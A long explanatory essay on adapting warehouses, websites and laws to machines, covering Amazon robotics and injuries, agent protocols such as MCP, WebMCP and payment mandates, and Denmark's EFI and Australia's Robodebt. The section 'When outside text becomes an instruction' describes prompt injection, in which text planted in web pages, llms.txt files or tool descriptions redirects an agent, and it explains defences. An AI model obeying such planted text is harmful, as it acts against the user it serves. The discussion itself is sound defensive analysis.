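The forecasts are hard to reconcile with Amazon's public statements. Earlier in 2025, Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, insisted that a warehouse with 1,000 employees would not have fewer as robots spread, because more orders would mean more errors for people to fix and more robots to maintain. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, contrasts that claim with the leaked plans. Brady's argument could hold for Amazon as a whole if sales grow fast enough, but the company's own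 analysts projected fewer employees at Stone Mountain.

*Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal plan, called Project Tetromino, to automate the depots where drivers collect parcels. A senior manager at Amazon's site in Tracy, California, was asked in October about the long-term effect of robots on warehouse jobs and called it uncertain, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

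### Productivity and the pace of work

Amazon estimates that warehouses like Shreveport will be 25% more productive. It hasn't published the baseline or separated the effect of the robots from that of the new building and software, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Narrower tests are more informative, though Amazon ran these too. In one, Robin, the arm that lifts parcels off conveyors, made about 1.16 million attempts with each of several methods for choosing which parcel to grab. The best machine-learning method succeeded 93.7% of the time, against 92.3% for a simple rule. In another, the version of Vulcan that puts goods into pods averaged 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people on the same floor averaged 243. That speed was not yet a reason to replace people with the arm.

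The largest change is that people pick items faster. Will Evans, a reporter for the investigative outlet Reveal, told Marketplace (2020) that Amazon expected about 100 items an hour from pickers who walked and up to 400 from those at robotic stations. Workers' online posts suggest a smaller increase, to two or three times the old rate in some cases. Walking had given pickers a break from reaching and grasping, and the higher targets filled that time with more of both.

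### Injuries

Amazon reported that injury rates were 8.5% lower in its robotic warehouses than in its others in 2023, and also lower in 2022. But robotic warehouses tend to differ from the others in age, layout and the goods they hold, and any of these could affect injuries.

Reveal and a coalition of unions reached the opposite conclusion using earlier records. Reveal found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its non-robotic ones, as Engadget reported. The unions found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% above the rate at non-robotic sites, according to OnLabor. These are also simple comparisons, with the same weakness as Amazon's.

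The best evidence comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024), which studied more than 140 American Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. It counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no absence. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025).

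Whether total injuries rise depends on how common each type was to begin with. If a conventional warehouse has *s* severe and *n* non-severe injuries a year, a robotic one of the same size would have

0.6*s* + 1.77*n*

This exceeds *s* + *n* whenever *n* is more than about half of *s*. The definitions may also explain part of the disagreement with Reveal and the unions. A sprain that puts someone on light duty for a month counts as non-severe here, and counting it as serious would make robotic sites look worse.

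The increase in non-severe injuries was sharp at the busiest times, such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. This suggests that the pace of work is a cause, although warehouses also hire many inexperienced workers then. In their posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as physically easier but more repetitive, and some reported burnout. The data end in 2020, so they don't cover Sequoia or Vulcan, which Amazon designed partly to reduce awkward reaching.

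In 2021 an internal Amazon team also studied people picking from robotic shelves and found that back injuries became more likely as the number of picks rose. A US Senate committee obtained the results during an 18-month inquiry. The team proposed a limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*. That averages 194 an hour, and a picker working at 400 items an hour would reach the limit in less than five hours if each item takes one movement.

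Amazon did not adopt the limit. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the company told the committee that the software the team had proposed had technical problems, and later added that a pilot had shown the measure to be ineffective. In its public rebuttal, Amazon argued that its deliveries had become faster over five years while injury rates fell. By the company's figures, injuries that caused absence dropped by 70% relative to hours worked between 2019 and 2025. But delivery speed is a poor guide to how fast workers are picking, because a parcel can also arrive sooner when Amazon stores the goods closer to the customer.

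### What people could run by hand

If every robot in a pod warehouse stopped, people could still pack, label, sort and load the goods that had already left storage, because they can reach the benches and loading docks where this work happens. They would be slower without the arms and conveyors. At Erith, staff were delivering orders from the site's depot two days after the fire, before the grid was back in service.

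With the robots switched off, getting goods out of storage would be much harder. Workers could walk onto Amazon's floor and pick from the pods they could get to, using ladders for the top compartments about 2.4 metres up, but they would need the software's record of which pod held each item and where a robot had last left it. Pods in the middle of a block might be out of reach, and workers couldn't simply push a loaded one aside because it can weigh several hundred kilograms. A site could probably fill some urgent orders this way, but far fewer orders than normal.

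Many of the goods at Shreveport are in Sequoia's containers, and to reach them people would have to get into a structure that Amazon built for robots. Ocado's grid would be even harder to work by hand, because people would have to unload each column from the top. After both fires, Ocado relied on its other warehouses instead. It could do this partly because Andover had handled only a tenth of its orders.

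## How are websites and software being rebuilt for AI agents?

Unlike Ocado's grid, which has no room for people, a website can serve people and machines at once. A train company that wants business from AI agents can keep its booking pages as they are and add a separate way for agents to book, usually an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another without going through the screens made for people. Companies have offered APIs for decades, mostly to programmers who read a manual and wrote code for one service at a time. AI companies, browser makers and payment firms are now designing shared formats, so that an agent can find out what a service offers and use it without custom code.

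### Two ways to book a train ticket

Suppose somebody asks an agent for a ticket from York to London next Friday morning for under £80. If the agent uses the ordinary website, it opens the page and reads a screenshot or the underlying text. It works out which box is for the departure station, types "York" and picks from the drop-down list. It opens the calendar, finds Friday and presses search. Then it compares the trains, selects one, and clicks through the pages on seats, insurance and passenger details until it reaches payment.

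The agent has to interpret the page at every step, and any step can go wrong. The calendar may open on the wrong month, a cookie notice may cover the search button, or the insurance box may already be ticked. If the company rearranges the page, an agent that used to succeed may fail. The most expensive mistake is clicking "pay" a second time when the page is slow to respond. Still, this method needs no cooperation from the train company, and a person watching sees the same page as the agent.

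With an API, the agent sends the station codes, the date and the number of passengers. The company's server returns a list of trains, each with a price and an identifier. The agent sends back the identifier of the train it wants, and the server holds a seat and confirms the total. The agent then sends a payment authorisation and receives a booking reference. A good API also prevents double purchases. The agent attaches a unique label (an idempotency key) to its request, and if the same label arrives twice, the server sells only one ticket.

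Using an API has weaknesses too. The company may have no API, or may open it only to approved partners. The API may also lack some of the website's features, such as applying a railcard or reserving a space for a bicycle. If the agent has misunderstood which Friday the customer meant, it will send a valid request for the wrong day. On the website, the customer might have noticed the wrong date in the calendar.

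### The Model Context Protocol

The most widely used of the new formats is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. About a year later, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Maintainers from several companies now run it.

A train company that adopts MCP sets up a server that offers a list of "tools", such as one for searching trains and another for booking. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. The agent's client software fetches the list and passes it to the language model. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. Since the July 2026 version, each request has carried the client's identity and capabilities, and the protocol itself keeps no memory between requests.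 If a booking takes several calls, the server issues something like a basket number, which the model must include in each later call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a model call tools without asking anyone. Its documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and log tool use for auditing. These recommendations use the word "SHOULD", whereas technical standards use "MUST" for requirements. The requirements in MCP's security section apply to servers, which must check inputs, control access and limit how often a tool runs. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still build an agent that never asks its user for confirmation and keeps no record of its tool use.

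The July version makes asking easier by letting a server respond to a call with a request for more input, after which the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm with the user before a tool deletes data or creates a project that costs money, according to a statement on the Model Context Protocol blog in July 2026. The server still relies on the client to actually ask a person.

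Employers gain some control too. Each request now includes the tool's name in its header, so a company's network can block a particular tool without reading the body of the message. Administrators can also approve a connection once for the whole organisation, and each employee gets it at first login. This is convenient and gives security staff one place to switch access off, but the employee whose files the agent reads may never have decided to allow it. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction, so a permission may still be in use days after it made sense to grant it.

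In July 2026 the MCP blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads don't reliably show how many people use MCP, because many developers' systems download a kit again each time they rebuild a program. But growth on this scale suggests that MCP is more than an experiment.

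### Web pages written for language models

A much simpler idea has spread widely and achieved little. In September 2024 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that websites publish a file called llms.txt, with a short summary of the site and a list of its important pages. A language model could read this instead of working through menus and page layouts. The file doesn't authorise or block anything, and the only record of its use is a line in the website's log if a machine fetches it.

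In *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, Linehan (2026) examined the logs of 137,210 domains that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a marketing-software company. In May 2026, 28% of them published the file, and 97% of those files received no requests. Ahrefs' customers are more technical than most site owners, so 28% is probably too high for the web as a whole. Requests for the remaining 3% of files came mostly from marketing tools and general crawlers, with about a fifth from AI companies' bots. No AI bot requested the file from a site that did not have one.

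Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) helps explain why so many sites publish llms.txt files even though few machines read them. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, collected 584,107 of these files and found that software had produced about two thirds of them from templates. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. Many owners of these sites may not know they have the file. Nearly a quarter of the files contained no links, although the format's main purpose is to list them.

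About 45% of the files mention MCP, nearly all because Wix inserts a line that points agents to an API. So the most common use of these files, which are written for language models, is to direct agents to an API instead of web pages.

When a site keeps separate text for machines, that text can contradict the site's other files. The fitness brand ProForm's llms.txt listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, but its robots.txt, the file crawlers consult for permission, allowed it. Customers visiting ProForm's ordinary pages would have had no reason to notice the mismatch.

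### Browser features that describe a page to agents

WebMCP is a compromise between clicking and a separate API. The agent stays on the ordinary web page, but the developer describes what the page's parts are for. A developer can add a name and description to an existing form. In an example from InfoQ (2026), this turns a form into a tool called "Search flights". For anything more complicated, the developer registers a tool in code, with a schema for its inputs. The agent then supplies the stations and date as values without having to operate the calendar.

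Chrome for Developers (2026) describes this as more reliable than clicking, since each click leaves room for misinterpretation. The tool runs visibly on the page, so the customer can watch. A site can also require confirmation for a sensitive step, though the developer decides whether to include that check. In a sample from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, which publishes the draft, a purchase goes ahead only if the user agrees; otherwise, the tool returns an error stating that the user cancelled. Any lasting record would come from the site's own order system and whatever the agent's maker keeps.

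WebMCP is still at an early stage. Chrome began a public trial with version 149 of the browser, and Google was still warning in October 2026 that the design could change. The draft specification, *WebMCP*, comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, and has one editor from Microsoft and two from Google. It is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. Companies have already started building on it. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had added support to the browser inside its ChatGPT desktop app, and PayPal is preparing its own checkout for it. An agent has to visit a page before it can learn whether the page has any tools, which limits their use for finding a service.

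Web developers who don't wait for a standard may make their sites harder for blind people to use. Web pages contain hidden labels for screen readers, which read pages aloud. In the minutes published as W3C TAG's *Incubation*, reviewers noted that some developers were already putting text for AI agents into those labels. Blind users may then have to listen to instructions meant for a machine. WebMCP could reduce the problem by giving this text its own place, although one reviewer saw arguments for using the accessibility labels instead.

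### Letting an agent pay

An agent that can find a ticket still needs a way to buy it that the seller and the bank will accept. Two rival protocols cover purchases by agents. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart.

Under UCP, as PPC Land explains, a shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its site, listing the functions it supports and the kinds of payment it takes. The agent sends a link to its own similar file, and the shop works out which functions both support. In Google's demonstration with a flower shop, the agent adds a $35 bouquet and applies a discount code, and the shop returns a total of $31.50. The shop remains the legal seller, and its order system keeps the record of the sale. ACP differs mainly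 in that merchants must first apply and submit their catalogues.

Neither protocol by itself proves that the customer wanted the bouquet. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to supply that proof. Its central device is the mandate, which Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes as a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised. One mandate covers the purchase and another the payment.

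For the train ticket, the customer would first sign open mandates for a York to London train on Friday morning, costing at most £80 and charged to a specific card. The agent shops within those limits. When it finds a train, the mandates close, which ties them to that ticket and its exact price. The customer approves the final purchase if present; otherwise, the agent authorises it under the limits signed earlier. Changing a mandate later invalidates its signature, so the bank and the train company can check after a dispute whether the purchase fell within the customer's terms. A companion standard from Mastercard and Google, Verifiable Intent, lets each of them see only the part it needs.

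This is a better record than most people have of their own online shopping. It also makes it practical for an agent to buy something without the person's final approval. Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, without the customer present. If the customer wrote the limits carelessly, the signed record would still show that they had agreed to the result.

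Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its passwordless login standards. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Google has not transferred UCP to a neutral foundation and remains its main contributor, although Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its technical council in April 2026.

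Use of the shopping protocols lags far behind the announcements. In May 2026 the company Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found 26 with a UCP file. The scan missed some use, because merchants can also reach Google's shoppers through their existing merchant accounts without hosting the file. Still, it suggests that almost nobody had adopted the protocol independently of Google. Walmart tried the rival system and reported that shoppers bought about a third as often through checkout inside ChatGPT as through links to its own site. Google added hotel booking to its AI search in August, but customers still complete flight bookings on the airline's website.

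### What a shared protocol changes

Shared protocols have an obvious economic attraction. If each of *a* assistants needs its own connection to each of *s* sellers, developers have to build

*a* × *s*

connections. With a common protocol each assistant and each seller needs only one, which makes

*a* + *s*

Fifty assistants and fifty sellers need 100 connections instead of 2,500 if each builds one for MCP. A train company with one MCP server can accept bookings from any assistant that supports MCP, so it has less reason to stay with a supplier that raises its prices or provides a poor model.

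The same company now depends on the protocol. The July version of MCP removed sessions, the continuing connections that let a server remember a client, so developers who had relied on them had to rewrite their software. The maintainers softened this with a new policy that features they plan to withdraw will keep working for at least twelve months. That may be too short for a railway that replaces its booking system every decade or two.

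In its July 2026 opinion *AI agents*, France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, accepts that common standards can encourage innovation. But it warns of the risk when a single operator governs them, and of newcomers having to comply with standards they did not help to write. It recommends open and collaborative development. MCP fits that recommendation better than UCP does, because Anthropic gave up formal ownership of it. But formal ownership is not the only concern. According to PPC Land, the regulator found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held over 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, so any standard those three ignored would have few users.

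A design can also become fixed before anyone formally adopts it. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group urged people to comment on WebMCP before "implementation momentum makes the current design effectively permanent." This was a discussion paper, not the consortium's view, but the concern is reasonable because browser makers and payment companies are already building on a draft.

Competition between protocols reduces this danger but adds cost. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. Two weeks later, the Japanese trade outlet Cloud Watch covered another, the Personal Agent Protocol, led by Meta and the software company Sierra. Large retailers can afford to support several protocols, but small ones will probably use whatever their website builder turns on, as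 Wix's customers did with llms.txt.

### Code repositories for coding agents

Software teams are making similar changes to their repositories, the collections of files that make up their programs. Coding agents can now read and edit these files and run tests on the result. Many teams have added an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md, that lists the commands for building and testing the program, the team's conventions, and any folders an agent should leave alone. A new employee would learn most of this from colleagues in the first week, but an agent may start each task knowing none of it.

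An agent has to process its instruction file on every task, which adds to the cost of running it. An outdated file can also mislead the agent. If the team changes its test command and forgets to update the file, the agent will run the wrong one. The file is worth having when it contains something the agent could not quickly find in the code, such as an unwritten team rule. A team can check this by giving an agent the same past tasks with and without the file and comparing how many it completes and how much the runs cost.

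Coding agents do seem to read this kind of text. In Linehan's data on llms.txt, Anthropic's Claude Code was the second most frequent visitor among named AI tools. John Mueller of Google called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read technical documentation. Repository instructions may also turn out to be temporary.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how AI agents change the role of specifications and tests in software engineering. A specification used to describe a program to the people building it. In spec-driven development, agents derive their plans, code and tests from the specification, so an ambiguous sentence can directly cause a fault. Tests used to come near the end of development, but agents now use the results throughout to decide what to do next. Human engineers spend less time writing code and more time setting goals and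 checking results.

Much of this helps people too, since clear specifications and thorough tests make a program easier for anyone to work on. Checking what the agents produce is difficult, however. Schieferdecker points out that traditional engineering documents were lasting records that a person had approved, while agents generate plans and drafts that they may overwrite or discard. So a reviewer may see the finished change but not the alternatives the agent tried and rejected.

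The volume of changes adds to the problem. A team that spends 20 hours a week reviewing 40 changes has half an hour for each. If agents raise the number to 120 and the team adds no reviewers, each change gets ten minutes. Automated tests can make up for some of the lost attention, but if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding.

Maintenance also depends on people knowing how a program behaves once it is running, and agents are doing some of the work of finding out. Honeycomb, which sells tools for investigating faults in live software, said in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. People still make most of the queries and may be learning from the agents' answers, so this figure doesn't show that engineers are losing the ability to diagnose faults. A team that wants to keep that ability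 could have its engineers diagnose some faults themselves.

### When outside text becomes an instruction

All these designs encourage agents to read text written by strangers, which creates a security problem called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. If a web page such as a hotel review contains an instruction addressed to the agent, the agent may obey it, whereas a person would ignore it.

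Common Crawl searched its llms.txt files for such text. It found 102 files with promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the owner's product, and ten that looked like attempts to take over the model. After reading the ten, the researchers judged four to be genuine, all from people who were joking or making a point about security. The researchers searched only for known phrases, so the true number is probably higher. The low count is mildly reassuring about llms.txt, but hardly anyone reads those files, and an attacker would have more to gain from a place that agents visit often and with permission to act.

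Structured formats offer partial protection because, for example, a price field that accepts only whole numbers can't contain written instructions. But MCP and WebMCP tools also come with descriptions in ordinary language, which the model must read to choose a tool, and whoever writes a description may benefit from that choice. MCP requires clients to treat labels describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it only recommends that clients check a tool's results before passing them to the model.

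The more dependable protection is to restrict what a deceived agent can do. An agent that can search for trains but can't pay for them cannot lose much money. One that holds a signed mandate for £80 can't use it to spend £800, though it might still buy from the seller that planted the text.

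## What happens when forms and laws are rewritten for computers?

A law that accepts only numbers can do more harm than a booking website whose price field accepts only numbers, because the law can decide whether somebody receives a benefit or owes a debt. Governments have good reasons to want such laws. A tax or benefits office handles millions of cases, and software can process a case very cheaply if every question in it has a definite answer. Denmark now asks its ministries to draft new laws so that software can process cases this way. Australia did not change its benefits law, but ran a scheme that applied a different rule from the one in the law.

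### Why software needs fixed categories

Suppose a council charges £50 for filing a form late, but an official may waive the charge if the delay was "reasonable in the circumstances". The official reads the applicant's letter, perhaps asks for a doctor's note, and compares the case with earlier ones. A conventional program can't do this, because it can only test conditions that are true or false according to data it already holds. So the council replaces the phrase with a limit of 14 days, which the program can check by subtracting one date from another.

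Somebody who spent three weeks in hospital now has to pay, while somebody who forgot for 13 days does not. A longer limit would excuse the patient, but also more of the people who forgot. No time limit can separate the two groups, because the length of a delay doesn't determine whether it was reasonable.

The council could add tick boxes for illness, bereavement and technical faults, but these only help people whose troubles the drafters foresaw. Others can tick "other", but then either an official reads the explanation, which cancels the saving, or nobody does. Some people will tick the nearest box instead. A man who missed the deadline because he was nursing a neighbour may tick "illness", and the council's records will then wrongly show that he was ill.

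The old phrase had drawbacks too. Two officials could read the same letter and disagree, and an articulate applicant probably did better than one who wrote badly. A 14-day limit is the same for everyone, and an applicant can check it with a calendar. Many people would accept a fixed rule in place of an official's judgment for a £50 charge, but few would accept one for a decision about taking a child into care.

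### Denmark's debt-collection system

Denmark found out how hard it is to automate laws written for officials when it tried to collect unpaid taxes, fines and fees with a single computer system. Olsen (2024) reports in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone* that the equivalent of 2,300 full-time staff collected these debts in 2003, spread across the tax service, the police, local councils and other bodies. Olsen heads the government secretariat that now promotes digital-ready law.

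In 2005 the Danish government moved all public debt collection to the tax administration, SKAT. Work on a new system, EFI (short for the Danish for "a common collection system"), began the next year. The aim was to treat debtors alike wherever they lived and to automate the work, according to *SKAT ud af krisen* (Skatteministeriet, 2015), the tax ministry's plan for repairing SKAT.

In outline, the job suits a computer. A public body sends in a claim, and the system checks that it is still valid, then sends a reminder or deducts money from the debtor's wages. Checking validity was the hard part, because different kinds of debt had different interest rates, fees, time limits, appeal rights and rules on deducting from wages, and public bodies had recorded their claims in different ways. If a public body had entered the wrong due date, for example, EFI could keep collecting a debt that had already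 expired.

SKAT was meanwhile losing the people who understood the old procedures. It hired hardly anyone between 2005 and 2013 and made much of its savings by not replacing experienced staff who left. It ran up to 200 IT systems, many poorly documented, and its suppliers understood better than SKAT did how the data and procedures fitted together. By late 2014 SKAT had 1,200 full-time posts for debt collection, about half the 2003 figure, according to the *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) by Rigsrevisionen, the state auditor. Some of that reduction may have been a real saving from merging offices.

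SKAT launched the first part of EFI in September 2013, years late. It knew some functions were missing but had not worked out how many people would have to do those tasks by hand, or for how long. It also knew wrong expiry dates in the old records would carry over into the new system. A year later it assigned 80% of its collection staff to fixing the problems, leaving 20% to collect debts.

EFI was the largest of six projects to modernise SKAT's computers. In its *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015), the auditor, Rigsrevisionen, reported that the six projects had together cost about 1.5 billion kroner (€200 million), almost three times the plan, and had saved 190 full-time posts out of an expected 905. It also found SKAT's disaster recovery plans for EFI unsatisfactory.

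In September 2015 the government's legal adviser reported that EFI was collecting debts unlawfully, and SKAT suspended all automatic collection. Reviewers concluded that repairing EFI would be extremely slow and difficult, so the government decided to abandon it. But SKAT couldn't simply switch it off, because other systems depended on it, as did the staff who were still collecting debts by hand.

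At that point SKAT held 20.5 million claims with a face value of about 74 billion kroner (€10 billion). Only a person could establish whether 7.5 million of them were still valid. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take all 1,200 staff about a year. The ministry expected to write off many claims instead, and it planned a law to suspend time limits for three years. It also cancelled plans to cut 315 posts, the number EFI was supposed to make unnecessary.

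### The growth of unpaid debt

The total kept rising while Denmark built a replacement called PSRM, reaching about 118 billion kroner by the end of 2018, according to Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019). PSRM was also late. In August 2019, only 47 of the roughly 800 public bodies due to use it had joined, some only partly. By the end of 2024 the total was about 161 billion kroner, 6 billion less than a year earlier, according to *15,3 milliarder kr. inddrevet i 2024* (2025) by Gældsstyrelsen, the new debt-collection agency.

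These totals overstate the loss. The agency receives debts that other bodies have already failed to collect, and many of the debtors have little money. Officials put the realistic value of the debt at 33.5 billion kroner in 2015 and about 44 billion in 2024. The face value more than doubled over that period, while the collectable part grew by roughly a third. This comparison is rough because parliament changed the collection rules between those years.

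EFI operated for two years, but its errors have lasted much longer. Gældsstyrelsen still warns debtors that their overview may include expired debts or debts that EFI miscalculated. One module of the old system also remains in use. The agency did not connect the citizens' debts held there to its online self-service until June 2025, according to Gældsstyrelsen's *En halv mia. kr. betalt i gæld til det offentlige* (2025).

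Olsen blames EFI's failure on complicated law and poor data, and the government's legal adviser also judged the law too complex for full IT support. The auditor put more weight on weak management. According to the ministry's own account, warnings from outside advisers and suppliers never reached SKAT's director. Simpler law would have made EFI easier to build, but SKAT would still have lacked proper accounts for each project and a plan for doing the work by hand. Canada's government also lacked such a plan when its Phoenix pay system failed.

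### Drafting laws for digital administration

In January 2018, all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be ready for digital administration from 1 July that year. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* sets out seven principles, which cover clear rules, digital communication, automated processing, shared concepts and data, data security, common public IT systems, and the prevention of fraud and errors. Ministries must assess each bill against the principles and explain any departure from them.

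The parties wanted objective criteria only where they make sense and no professional discretion is needed. They hoped that automating simple cases would give specialists more time for difficult ones, such as those about a child's welfare. They also promised other channels for people who cannot use digital services.

Under the fourth principle, drafters should consider rewording a law so that it fits data the state already holds. Olsen's example is a rule that farms above a certain size must report their fertiliser use. The rule measures size by farmland area rather than revenue, because land registers and subsidy applications already record the area. This is easy to administer and hard to dispute, but a grower who earns a lot from a few heavily fertilised hectares could fall below the threshold. The political scientist James Scott described this kind of simplification as making a society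 "legible" to the state.

Cameras led to a larger change in the law on environmental zones, the parts of cities that restrict older diesel vans and lorries. Police used to check windscreen stickers by eye. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) explains that cameras now read number plates and software looks the vehicles up in a register. Because a number plate identifies the vehicle but not the driver, parliament made the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility. Someone who lends a van to a friend may therefore have to persuade the friend to do so.

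Supporters can cite practical gains. When Denmark decided to send €150 to people on certain benefits, the law defined eligibility by type of benefit and date. The state paid 2.2 million people automatically with little casework, and anyone the software had missed could still apply. The business authority also gained the power to check company accounts automatically as firms file them, which catches errors early and frees staff for targeted audits.

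Olsen also reports that the secretariat has screened more than 1,200 draft bills since 2018, and that ministries changed over three quarters of those it commented on. These figures show that the secretariat has influence, but they don't measure whether citizens are better off. The 2021 evaluation relied on opinions to assess the effect on citizens. Half of the interest groups and researchers it surveyed thought the effort had helped at least somewhat to make digitisation respect people's legal rights, while a third saw little or no effect. Older laws had hardly changed, and 63% of the senior officials interviewed said their ministry had not systematically reviewed its existing legislation.

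Parliament changed the law on debt collection so that, where records leave reasonable doubt, the tax ministry may apply standard assumptions instead of having someone inspect every claim. Olsen puts the number of records at 24 million, covering about €2 billion of debt. Checking them all by hand would have taken a disproportionate effort, and giving up on collection would have rewarded people who had not paid. Still, an assumption that is right for most debtors will be wrong for some, who may have to notice the mistake themselves.

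Collection has improved since then. The agency recovered 15.3 billion kroner in 2024, up from 14.6 billion the year before. It credits the increase partly to new rules that let it deduct money from wages automatically, and partly to earlier action against companies with large debts. This is some evidence that simpler law helps.

*Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* describes a new principle, administrative law by design, which developed after faulty programming led to unlawful decisions. The principle makes authorities responsible for building legal requirements into their systems.

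### Robodebt and averaged income

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The government planned to apply it to more than 850,000 cases and expected to collect over A$1 billion, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales.

Under Australian law, a fortnight's benefit payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services had earnings data from the tax office, but these often gave a total for a much longer period. The department spread the total evenly across the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what people had reported while on benefit.

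Take somebody who earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The person correctly reports zero each time, and the tax office correctly records $26,000 for the year. Averaging gives

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

for every fortnight. The person now seems to have hidden $1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The department would then calculate an overpayment of

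13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

The true overpayment is zero. Nobody had entered a wrong figure, but averaging discarded the information about when the person earned the money.

The method works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford gives the example of students, whose academic year does not line up with the tax year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about the problem in 2017 but doubted that the department could really be making such a mistake.

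The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but the royal commission into the scheme found that the department had done so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and other information to support the result.

### Who had to prove the debt

Robodebt also changed who had to establish the facts. Previously, a compliance officer contacted the recipient, examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the recipient received an income figure and had to show that it was wrong. Anyone who could not do so faced a debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to the commission's report as reposted by Self-Employed Australia. In the example above, the penalty would add $585 to the false debt.

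Disproving a debt often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department could legally compel others to produce such documents. A former café worker whose employer had closed had no such power. The department avoided the cost of investigating, and the work fell to people much less able to do it.

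Danish administrative law calls the duty that Robodebt reversed the inquisitorial principle. It requires an authority to establish the facts itself before it decides a case. *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law* (Motzfeldt, 2024) argues that incorrect decisions in Denmark's digital administration now challenge this principle there too.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. The scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019 and settled a class action a year later.

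Denmark's owner-liability rule for environmental zones is also a simplification that suits a machine, but parliament debated and enacted it. Australia's parliament had not replaced the fortnightly test with averaging, so people who received a debt notice couldn't find the rule behind it in the legislation.

### Rules as code

"Rules as code" means writing a law's logic as a program and publishing it alongside the law's text. Drafters and programmers first list the facts that the law depends on, such as age, residence and income. They then write the conditions and test them on invented people. France has developed OpenFisca, open software for this, since 2011, New Zealand's government ran trials in 2018, and New South Wales published a coded version of its community gaming regulation in 2020. These projects remain fairly small, and the code is generally only a guide, while the written law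 decides disputes.

Writing the code can expose ambiguities. Imagine a fare discount for people who are "under 25 or studying and on a low income". A programmer has to choose between two readings:

(under 25 or studying) and on a low income

under 25 or (studying and on a low income)

A well-paid 22-year-old gets the discount only under the second reading. If drafters notice the ambiguity while preparing the bill, they can fix it with a few words. Otherwise a court may have to decide years later, after offices have applied different readings.

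Published code also makes it easier to check what an authority has done. If Australia had published its fortnightly test as a program, a legal centre could have entered 13 fortnights at $2,000 and 13 at zero, and seen that the person owed nothing. Many such results would have been strong evidence that the department was applying some other rule. But a department could still run different code from the code it published, so an auditor would need to compare the two.

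Consistency has a drawback, because an error in shared code affects everyone, whereas an official who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong. A correction to the code also reaches everyone, as long as somebody notices the error and reopens the old decisions.

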